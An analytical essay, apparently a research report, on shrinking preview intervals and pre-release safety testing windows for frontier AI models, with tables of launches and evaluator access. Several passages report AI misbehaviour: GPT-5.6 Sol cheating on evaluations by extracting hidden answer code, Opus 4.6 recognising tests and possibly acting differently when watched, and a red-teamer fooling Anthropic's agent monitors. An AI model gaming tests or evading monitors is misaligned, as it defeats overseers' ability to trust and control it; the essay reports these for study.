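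At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed separate commitments at the White House on independent audits and better internal controls. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration had announced no means of enforcing them.

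## Same-day launches and the time left for testing

Officials probably did most of their review of GPT-6 Astra before its one-day preview began. A developer can also test a model privately for weeks and then release it without a preview. The preview interval for a same-day launch is zero, but testing before the launch may have lasted months, days or no time at all.

GPT-5 had no interval between limited preview and general availability, but outsiders tested it extensively before its launch in August 2025. OpenAI arranged for them to test whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it gave them early versions of the model, some without the usual safeguards and some with the written reasoning visible. METR, a non-profit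 that measures what AI models can do without human help, was one of the testers. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its GPT-5 report under 7 August, the day of the launch, so METR had finished the work by then.

Customers can have early access too. The biotechnology company Amgen had evaluated GPT-5 and was using it in its work by launch day, according to a testimonial in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the model's April 2026 release. The GPT-5.6 preview two months later had only about 20 partners. OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 trial while it was under way but mentioned the GPT-5.5 trial only afterwards, so only the GPT-5.6 trial counts towards a preview interval.

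### Four launches without a preview

| Model | Date | Open on the first day | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | Sonnet for free users, Opus for $20 subscribers, both in the API | Haiku, the smallest model |
| GPT-4o (text and images) | 13 May 2024 | Free, Plus and Team users, and the API | Enterprise access, new voice and video features |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Website, API and downloadable weights | Nothing |
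| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and the API | Enterprise and education customers, a week later |

Anthropic opened its API to customers in 159 countries on the day it announced Claude 3, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Free users got Sonnet, the middle model, and had to pay for Opus, the most capable one (Neowin's *Anthropic reveals Claude 3 AI LLMs*). Since anyone in those countries could buy Opus that day, it had no interval between limited preview and general availability.

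GPT-4o's interval of zero days applies only to text and images. In *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, OpenAI promised Plus subscribers a test version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". Developers could use text and images immediately, but TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT’s big, free update with GPT-4o is rolling out now* that OpenAI planned to offer audio and video in the API to a small group of trusted partners first. A single model can therefore skip the limited preview for some abilities and have one for others.

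R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most openly released of the four. DeepSeek put it on its website and in its API and published the weights on the same day, under a licence that let anyone modify the model, sell products built on it or use its answers to train another model (DeepSeek, 2025). Once the weights were public, DeepSeek could not have withdrawn R1 if testers had found a serious fault. METR published an evaluation on 5 March, 44 days after the release, without DeepSeek's involvement.

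OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 to free users on launch day (Android Authority, 2025). Free users could send only a limited number of requests before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, and they received the full reasoning ability more slowly (Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users*). Nearly 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a gradual rollout could expose a very large audience to a fault within days.

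### Competition

Competition is the most common explanation for same-day launches. People involved in OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A developer that keeps a model in preview for a month may lose customers to a rival that skips the preview.

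Competition also weakens the safety argument for waiting, because releasing a model to the public adds less harm if people can already download a similar one. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and advertised it as performing on a par with OpenAI's o1. After that, a company with a model of about that level had less reason to hold it back.

However, developers with strong competitors have also used previews. Google was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT when it put Bard behind a waitlist, and OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it. Competition can give a company as much reason to announce a model early as to release it early, and a company that does both can still have a long preview interval. Competition therefore explains why companies hurry better than it explains why they began to announce and release models on the same day.

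### Serving capacity

More chips and cheaper models make it easier to serve everyone at once. OpenAI charged developers $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. Less than two years later, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, about 4% of that price. Price is only a rough guide to cost, and a reasoning model writes many more tokens per answer, but a drop that large probably means serving costs fell too. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, which let other companies run the model on their own machines.

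But the developers still rationed access. With GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the queue with a cap on messages. The free allowance depended on "usage and demand", and ChatGPT switched users who had exhausted it to GPT-3.5. Plus subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. In February 2025, between the launches of GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI was so short of GPUs that Plus subscribers had to wait six days for GPT-4.5. Capacity probably did grow, but a same-day launch doesn't show that there was enough to meet demand.

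### Safeguards from earlier models

OpenAI built many of GPT-3's filters while the first customers were using the model. Developers of later models could start with existing filters, usage rules and monitoring systems, so they had less to build during a preview.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest description of this reuse. It covers regression tests, which check that a new model resists attacks that testers found against earlier ones. Half of the prompts in one set came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which made it harder for the model to pass by memorising known attacks. OpenAI also based a monitoring system on the one it had used on Astra inside the company. This is only indirect evidence about the launches of 2024 and 2025, but GPT-4o's launch fits this explanation, because on the first day OpenAI released text and image features,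 which ChatGPT already had, and held back the new kind of voice conversation.

Existing safeguards help less when a model can do something new. In April 2026, Anthropic's public models had no block on requests for hacking help, and the company had to build one before it could sell a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

### Smaller steps between versions

If a new model is only slightly better than one already on sale, much of the evidence about the older model still applies. METR used this argument in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model from November 2025. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase was 18%, so METR could rely partly on its analysis of GPT-5.

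Four successive increases of 18% nearly double the time horizon, but a reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one would never see a large change. To account for this, METR estimated how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. It judged that even a model with a time horizon of 20 hours, its upper bound, would not be capable enough to pose the dangers it was studying.

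Some of the next releases were larger steps. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, its standard method gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, four times the figure for Codex-Max. METR didn't consider that number reliable, for reasons also relevant to automated testing. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its previous releases, and for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely.

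This explanation also doesn't fit GPT-5 well, at least by OpenAI's own description. The company advertised "leaps in accuracy, speed, reasoning" but still released the model on the day it announced it.

### Automated testing

Automated testing can fit months of attacks into days. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which 10,000 chips could complete in about 70 hours. Automation also reduces how much staff have to read. For Codex-Max, METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 look for cheating in 385 test runs. The monitor flagged 27, which METR's staff read, confirming cheating in 14. In a separate check on known cases, the monitor caught 95% of the cheating.

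After the tests have run, people still have to decide what the results mean. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's standard test set-up than any public model METR had evaluated there. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, so it couldn't settle on a single trustworthy figure.

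Automation explains shorter evaluation windows better than it explains the lack of a preview. A company that finishes its tests early can still admit customers in stages, since real users encounter problems that its automated tests don't cover. Competition gives developers a reason to skip the preview, and the other changes make skipping it easier. How much each contributed is unknown, because they all happened over the same few years.

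### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, five days before o3's release, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter. They described less thorough tests, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the risks.

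For comparison, GPT-4's testers had up to six months. One person familiar with that testing said some dangerous abilities did not come to light until two months in. Another, familiar with o3's testing, called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

The Financial Times' sources also criticised the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to checking whether people could customise its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. These checks need special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done them only on older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that the developer may train further. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to test a different model from the one released.

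OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests, that it followed best practices and disclosed its methods, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks.

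Eight people is a substantial number for a report of this kind, and the critics included people with direct knowledge of the tests. But the six months and the few days are not directly comparable, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 after training, while the few days were the time particular people had with a later model. Someone who worked full time on o3 for a week could have put in as many hours as any of GPT-4's outside experts, who spread their work over several months.

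Spreading the testing over time still mattered, because OpenAI changed GPT-4 between rounds. The experts could check whether a repair had worked, and they had time to think of new attacks. A tester with one week has little chance of doing either. OpenAI's answer about automation meets this objection only if the company also reran the tests after each repair, which automation makes much easier.

Outside testers may have had o3 for longer than the report suggests. miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes two figures for how long METR worked on o3 and o4-mini, 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR. An AI model did most of the work on the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so these quotations are weak evidence against the accounts of eight people. The list and the report could also both be right if METR began with an early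 checkpoint and others received a later version only days before release.

Within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI cut a risk from its pre-release testing. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer test before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election, and planned to address that risk by other means. A developer can save time by dropping tests or by running them faster, and the length of the testing window alone doesn't show which has happened.

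GPT-4o had drawn the same complaint before o3 did. Windows Central cited a 2024 report that OpenAI had invited staff to GPT-4o's launch party before the safety team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. If the report is accurate, OpenAI set the date of a same-day launch before it knew the test results.

### Evaluation windows that outsiders have disclosed

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also found that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, according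 to its note on the model, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Disclosed time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before release | About 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | At most 5 |
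| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November, when it sent OpenAI a draft | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

All of these windows are less than half as long as the European standard. That alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the code, because the standard covers only "most" evaluations and the code dates from July 2025, after GPT-4.5's release. Longer windows also have a drawback. Charnock and colleagues noted that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators test something quite different from what the public gets.

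Testers can also have less time with the final version of a model than the dates suggest. METR got its first checkpoint of Codex-Max on 4 November and another on the 7th. It received OpenAI's answers to its most important questions on the 10th, and learned on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, but it collected its main results in the roughly two days between that warning and 14 November, when it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

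The British institute spent its three days with Claude Opus 4.6 testing only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute found no sabotage, but it had tried a limited number of scenarios and warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. When shown a real and a simulated conversation, Opus 4.6 identified the simulated one 80% of the time.

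Apollo Research, an experienced evaluator, received an early checkpoint of the same model on 24 January and another two days later. It saw no glaring misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results meant much. Better experiments would have taken a significant amount of time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and told readers not to count the tests as evidence either way.

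OpenAI reported fixing a problem with GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the British institute could not verify that the final configuration worked. The public had to rely on OpenAI and the testers it had hired. Evaluators need time after the last fix, when the developer is usually most eager to release, so a longer testing window might not have been enough unless it included that time.

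An outside tester may get no time with a model before its release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get it beforehand, so the model still had outside testing. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before that model launched the same week.

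Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues gave the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. With these, an evaluator needs far fewer samples to estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer. They wrote that in one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

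### Windows that nobody discloses

These figures show that some outside evaluators had two weeks or less with important models in 2025 and 2026. They don't show what was typical, because miclchen's list leaves out the many models for which nobody published the length of outside testing. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, describes the versions METR received, including one without safeguards, but gives no dates.

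The unreported testing windows could be longer or shorter than the known ones. Evaluators who felt rushed have a reason to mention the time as a limitation, which would make short windows easier to find. But developers may prefer to publish longer windows and leave out very short ones. We don't know which effect is stronger, so we can't correct for either.

Contracts add to the problem because OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and get its approval before publishing work on unreleased models. According to excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, and those terms might include how long assessors have access. METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for secrets and did not change its conclusions because of it. But METR warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public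 information, and that the public should not treat METR's evaluation as formal oversight.

There is even less information about the developers' own tests, which probably account for most of the testing. The table would look the same if a company gave outside testers less time and tested for longer itself, or did the opposite.

Some outside testing is not tied to a model's launch. Early in 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, playing a hostile model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Those weeks don't count towards any model's evaluation window, but what Anthropic learned could make later releases safer.

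## Whether preview intervals have shrunk

Twenty of the launches described so far, by six companies, have dates good enough to compare. Their median preview interval was 180 days in 2019–2022, zero days in 2023–2025 and one day in 2026. This supports the claim that previews have become shorter, but how much they shortened depends on the end date, which launches are missing and why each developer waited.

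In the table, a preview ends when the first channel opens to anyone. The "latest opening" column instead gives the time to the last dated step after that, such as the day developers got access to the model behind a chatbot or the day Google declared a model generally available. Waits that have not ended are counted up to 5 December 2026.

| Model or product | Preview began | Opened to anyone | Days | Days to latest opening | Main reason for the wait |
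|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full size) | Early May 2019 | 5 November 2019 | About 185 | About 185 | Safety |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 525 | 525 | Safety, in part |
| DALL·E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 | 211 | Safety, then growth |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Same day | 0 | 91 | None |
| Bard | 6 February 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 | 93 | Unclear |
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | 4 May 2023 | 86 | 86 | Capacity and safety |
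| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day | 0 | At least 139 | Capacity (developers only) |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 | Up to 305 | Safety and capacity |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | Same day | 0 | 0 | None |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Same day | 0 | 0 | None |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 | 117 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | 0 | 0 | None |
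| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | 0 | 6 | Capacity (Plus plan only) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Same day | 0 | 84 | None |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | 0 | 7 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Not so far | More than 242 | More than 242 | Safety, perhaps also capacity |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same day | 0 | 0 | None |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 | 13 | Government request |
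| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Same day | 0 | 11 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 1 | At most 4 | Capacity, according to OpenAI |

The claim combines four premises:

1. The intervals fell.
2. The models compared are alike.
3. The dating rule stayed the same.
4. The sample is fair.

### The medians

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, or the point halfway between the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries.

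- **2019–2022:** 0, 175, 185, 525. The median is (175 + 185) ÷ 2 = 180 days.
- **2023–2025:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 86, 93, 117, 298. The sixth of the eleven values is 0.
- **2026:** 0, 0, 1, 13, more than 242. The third of the five values is 1.

The median interval for 2023–2025 is zero days, even though the public waited about three months or more for four of the launches. The mean, which reflects those waits, fell from 221 days to 54. The 2026 mean is known only to be at least 51 days, and Mythos Preview accounts for nearly all of that.

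Chance could explain some of this pattern, because there are so few launches. Seven of the 15 launches before 2026 had a preview, including three of the first four. Of the 1,365 possible sets of four launches, 315 (23%) include at least three with a preview, so the higher share of previews in the early years could easily be luck. The longer early waits are harder to attribute to luck. When the 15 waits are ranked from shortest to longest, only 63 sets of four (4.6%) have a combined rank at least as high as that of the four earliest launches. But this figure overstates the evidence that waits have shrunk, because the calculation treats the launches as independent and one company made most of them.

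### Waits that have not ended

Mythos Preview has been closed to the public for at least 242 days, and the full wait is still unknown. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. Leaving it out would bias the result towards short waits, since the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating 242 days as the full wait would also understate it.

The usual remedy is a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates the share of launches still closed after *t* days as

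*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

multiplying over every day up to *t* on which a model opened. Here *d*ᵢ is the number of models that opened on that day and *n*ᵢ the number still waiting just before. In 2026, two of the five opened on day 0, which leaves 3/5 closed. Astra opened on day 1, leaving 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5, and GPT-5.6 on day 13, leaving 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5. The share first falls below half on day 1, so the median is again one day.

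The method assumes that a model still in preview has the same chance of general release as any other model that has been in preview as long. That assumption is doubtful for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never planned to release it generally and offered its partners a successor after 63 days. However, the median stays at one day whether the model's wait is counted until that upgrade, counted until December or treated as never ending.

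### Whether the models are alike

The 20 launches include chatbots, image and video generators, and models with published weights. OpenAI had more reason to hesitate over GPT-2 than over ChatGPT, because it could not take back GPT-2's weights once it had published them. But DeepSeek published R1's weights without any preview, so the type of release doesn't determine how long a developer waits.

OpenAI's numbered language models make the closest comparison:

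| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 525 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

The preview interval clearly shrank, in one step between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But it grew for OpenAI's image and video generators, from 175 days for DALL·E 2 to 298 for Sora. Two products are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a company can shorten previews for a familiar kind of product and still preview a new kind for longer.

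Bard, Sora and o3 are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that the public got a different version of the model from the one the company had announced. Counting the versions separately, and treating Bing Chat as an early preview of GPT-4, turns the 11 launches of 2023–2025 into 13 models. Three of these were never released to the public, GPT-4 was released after 35 days, and the other nine had no announced preview, so the median interval is still zero.

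One model can also have two names, as with Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic later did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Counting Mythos 5 separately would add a wait of more than 179 days and raise the 2026 median from one day to seven.

### Other end dates and other selections

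| Launches and rule | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, first channel to open | 180 | 0 | 1 |
| All 20, latest opening | 198 | 84 | 11 |
| Only launches that had a preview | 185 | 105 | 13 |
| Only OpenAI's launches | 180 | 0 | 7 |
| Only safety cases | 185 | 298 | More than 242 |

With the later end date, the median still falls, but it no longer reaches zero in 2023–2025. The 84-day median is Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, which depends on when Google declared the model generally available, even though anyone could already use it. If that interval counts as zero, the median for the whole period drops to seven days.

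The labels also changed over the years. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 during its "private beta" but not to ChatGPT or GPT-4.5 during their "research previews", so a history based on labels would confuse restricted releases with open ones.

Fable 5's interval could also end on a later date, because the government's order took the model offline three days after its launch. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) therefore gives two dates for it, the June launch and 1 July, when access returned. If only lasting access counts, the interval was 22 days, which would raise the 2026 median in the second row from 11 days to 13.

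The interval could also end when a model is released in Europe. That would make it 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in its web app, but the median would still be 84 days. European release dates also depend on factors that have little to do with previews. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* points to stricter enforcement of data-protection rules in the EU and slow clarification of how they apply to language models. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases.

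A more common mistake is to compare intervals that start at different events. GPT-2's "nine months" start at its announcement in February 2019, before any outsider had the full version, and GPT-4's "seven months" start at the end of its training. GPT-5's zero is counted from its launch, so comparing it with either figure exaggerates the decline.

### Safety previews alone

The safety row contains GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 from the first period, Sora from the second and Mythos Preview from the third. These previews became rarer but not shorter, and most of the fall in the overall median comes from launches with no preview.

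The classification is debatable, but none of the alternatives considered here produces anything like the drop to zero. OpenAI also presented o3's preview as safety research, and including it gives a median of 208 days for 2023–2025. Also including Bard and Bing Chat lowers that to 105 days. If GPT-5.6 counts because officials were worried about hacking, the 2026 median is halfway between 13 days and a number above 242, so it is at least 128 days.

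However, the safety row can't show whether developers became less cautious. If a developer used to hold models back for safety and now releases them at once, its new models are left out of the row rather than counted as intervals of zero. To measure that change, one would need a list of models that were equally dangerous for their time and a count of how many got a preview.

### Launches missing from the table

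All the table's entries for 2019–2022 are from OpenAI. The company made 12 of the 20 launches, and Microsoft built Bing Chat on an OpenAI model. The table has no early figures for other developers, so the dates can show that OpenAI shortened its previews but not that the industry did.

OpenAI would make up a smaller share of a broader list. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report based mainly on one online tracker, counts 223 language-model releases by ten developers from June 2018 to July 2026. OpenAI made 63 of them (28%), compared with 60% of the launches here. Only eight of the 223 came before 2023, so even a complete early sample would be small.

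Same-day launches are easy to overlook because they are in the news for only a day or two, while a preview produces months of coverage about who has access. Missing even a few of them would greatly change the median for 2019–2022. GPT-J and BLOOM, which Solaiman classed as fully open, may have been omitted. If both count as frontier models and neither had a preview, the median falls from 180 days to 88. One more such launch would bring it to zero, and preview intervals would no longer show a decline.

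Models that outsiders never got access to are also missing. Gopher and Imagen, which Solaiman classed as fully closed, have no preview interval because nobody announced outside access. Counting them as unfinished waits would raise the early median to 355 days. Adding all four models returns it to 180 days. That match is a coincidence, but the changes show that a few decisions about which models to include can move the median far in either direction.

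Unreleased models could matter more today. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear some internal models are too unsafe to release. If their companies agree, the public may never get those models, and the wait for them won't appear in any list of launches.

The median of zero for 2023–2025 is much more reliable. Four of those 11 launches had a preview, so the median would rise above zero only if the missing launches included at least three more with previews and no same-day launches. Many of the missing launches probably had no preview.

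### The limited previews of 2026

The 2026 previews disprove the strong form of the claim, that the interval only ever gets shorter. Three of the five launches that year had a preview, compared with four of 11 in 2023–2025. But two of those three previews were far shorter than any earlier one in the table, the shortest of which lasted 86 days.

It is doubtful whether previews also became more common, because these five launches include the year's most disputed ones. Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six from January to 22 September, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news story. These two companies made four of the five launches in the table. If those four are among the 14 and the other ten opened on the day they were announced, the two companies' median preview interval is zero and only three of the 14 had a preview. GPT-5.5 was one such launch.

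Each of the three previews also had a different main reason, so their average length would not help much in predicting the length of the next one. A new model with unusually dangerous abilities might spend months with selected partners, or a day if officials and testers finish their work in private.

### New models arrive more often

A company can release models more often without shortening its previews, because the previews can overlap. The pace of new releases, though often cited as evidence, therefore doesn't show that previews have shrunk.

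Model releases have clearly become more frequent. *Prompt Migration* (2025), a study of how software copes with changing models, reports two or three major language-model releases in 2020 and 15 to 18 in 2024. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026, with a family launched on one day counted as a single release. Keenable's count is wider and includes many smaller models.

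| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers (Keenable) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Seven developers (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic (Segreto) | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI (Segreto) | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Keenable gives no average for 2026; the 3.9 is 212 days divided by 55 releases.

Segreto warned that much of the industry's acceleration comes from more companies releasing models. If seven companies each release a model every 56 days, evenly spread, a new one appears every eight days even if none of them speeds up. Anthropic and OpenAI each did speed up, but Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026.

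The same effect can occur inside one company. 新智元 reported that Anthropic's average gap between releases shrank from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. But the dates it gives for three successive Opus models, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, are 57 and 60 days apart. Anthropic was selling more kinds of model, and new Opus models were not coming out any faster.

Releases can also come faster without each one improving on the best available model. In Keenable's data, the average time between models that took the lead on one benchmark index fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

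Frequent releases make it more likely that a model in a long preview will be overtaken before general release. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using data from the research group Epoch AI, that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A 180-day preview would last more than three times as long. This is a plausible reason for developers to drop long previews, but the dates alone can't prove it.

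### Use inside the company

A developer may use a model extensively before its preview begins. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release, and a company may keep some models internal for their whole lifetime.

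*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems, so a model on general sale can also be internally deployed. The paper uses "unreleased" only for models that no one outside the developer has, which are the models relevant to how long the public waits.

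It is hard to say whether that wait has become longer. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its main training and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. It argues that companies now release models fairly quickly after training and testing, mostly because of competition. Six weeks for Mythos Preview would fit this view, but that figure is a minimum and excludes the wait after the announcement.

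The lead can grow in capability even if it doesn't grow in time. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a two-month lead represents as much progress as a four-month lead did before. He also pointed out that public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

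Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from the METR study to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models for each day from late February to late September 2026, counting internal models from when most employees could use them. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on AECI, an index of capability, or 5.4 points if the period when Fable was offline is included. The comparison covers seven months at one company, so it shows the size of the gap but not its trend. Outsiders can't easily check the wider findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk.

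A short preview may reveal little about this lead. OpenAI's Astra was in preview for only one day, but Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex, wrote that it was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". It had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him and notes that on 8 September, four days after subscribers began to get Astra, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by a next-generation model that it described as "significantly more capable".

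Researchers disagree about whether companies will continue releasing their best models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would use their largest models only to train cheaper ones for sale.

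Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay to grow as well. A public release requires misuse filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work and extra training for tasks such as making slides. He argues that this work slows a company's own research. He proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Under this rule, a company that delayed general availability would also delay its next model.

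## What a shorter preview gives up

The usual argument for longer previews has three premises, each true of only some faults in a model: the faults take time to find, people can find them during a preview while they affect only a small group, and the developer then repairs them before everyone else gets the model. If all three hold, a developer that cuts a preview from two months to a day gives up repairs it would otherwise have made in time.

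### A fault that appears once in a million sessions

Take again a fault that appears on average once in a million sessions, this time with a preview of 10,000 sessions a day for 60 days. That makes 600,000 sessions, so the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

If the developer skips the preview and the public holds 100 million sessions a day, the fault appears about 100 times on the first day. If the developer notices it that evening and takes seven more days to repair it while the model stays in use, the fault appears about 800 times in total.

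Repairing the fault after the preview catches it takes another seven days, but at 10,000 sessions a day those days add only 0.07 cases on average. If the preview misses the fault, the 800 cases still occur after public release.

| Length of preview | Chance of showing the fault | Average number of cases in all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 800 |
| 1 day | 1% | 790 |
| 13 days | 12% | 700 |
| 60 days | 45% | 440 |

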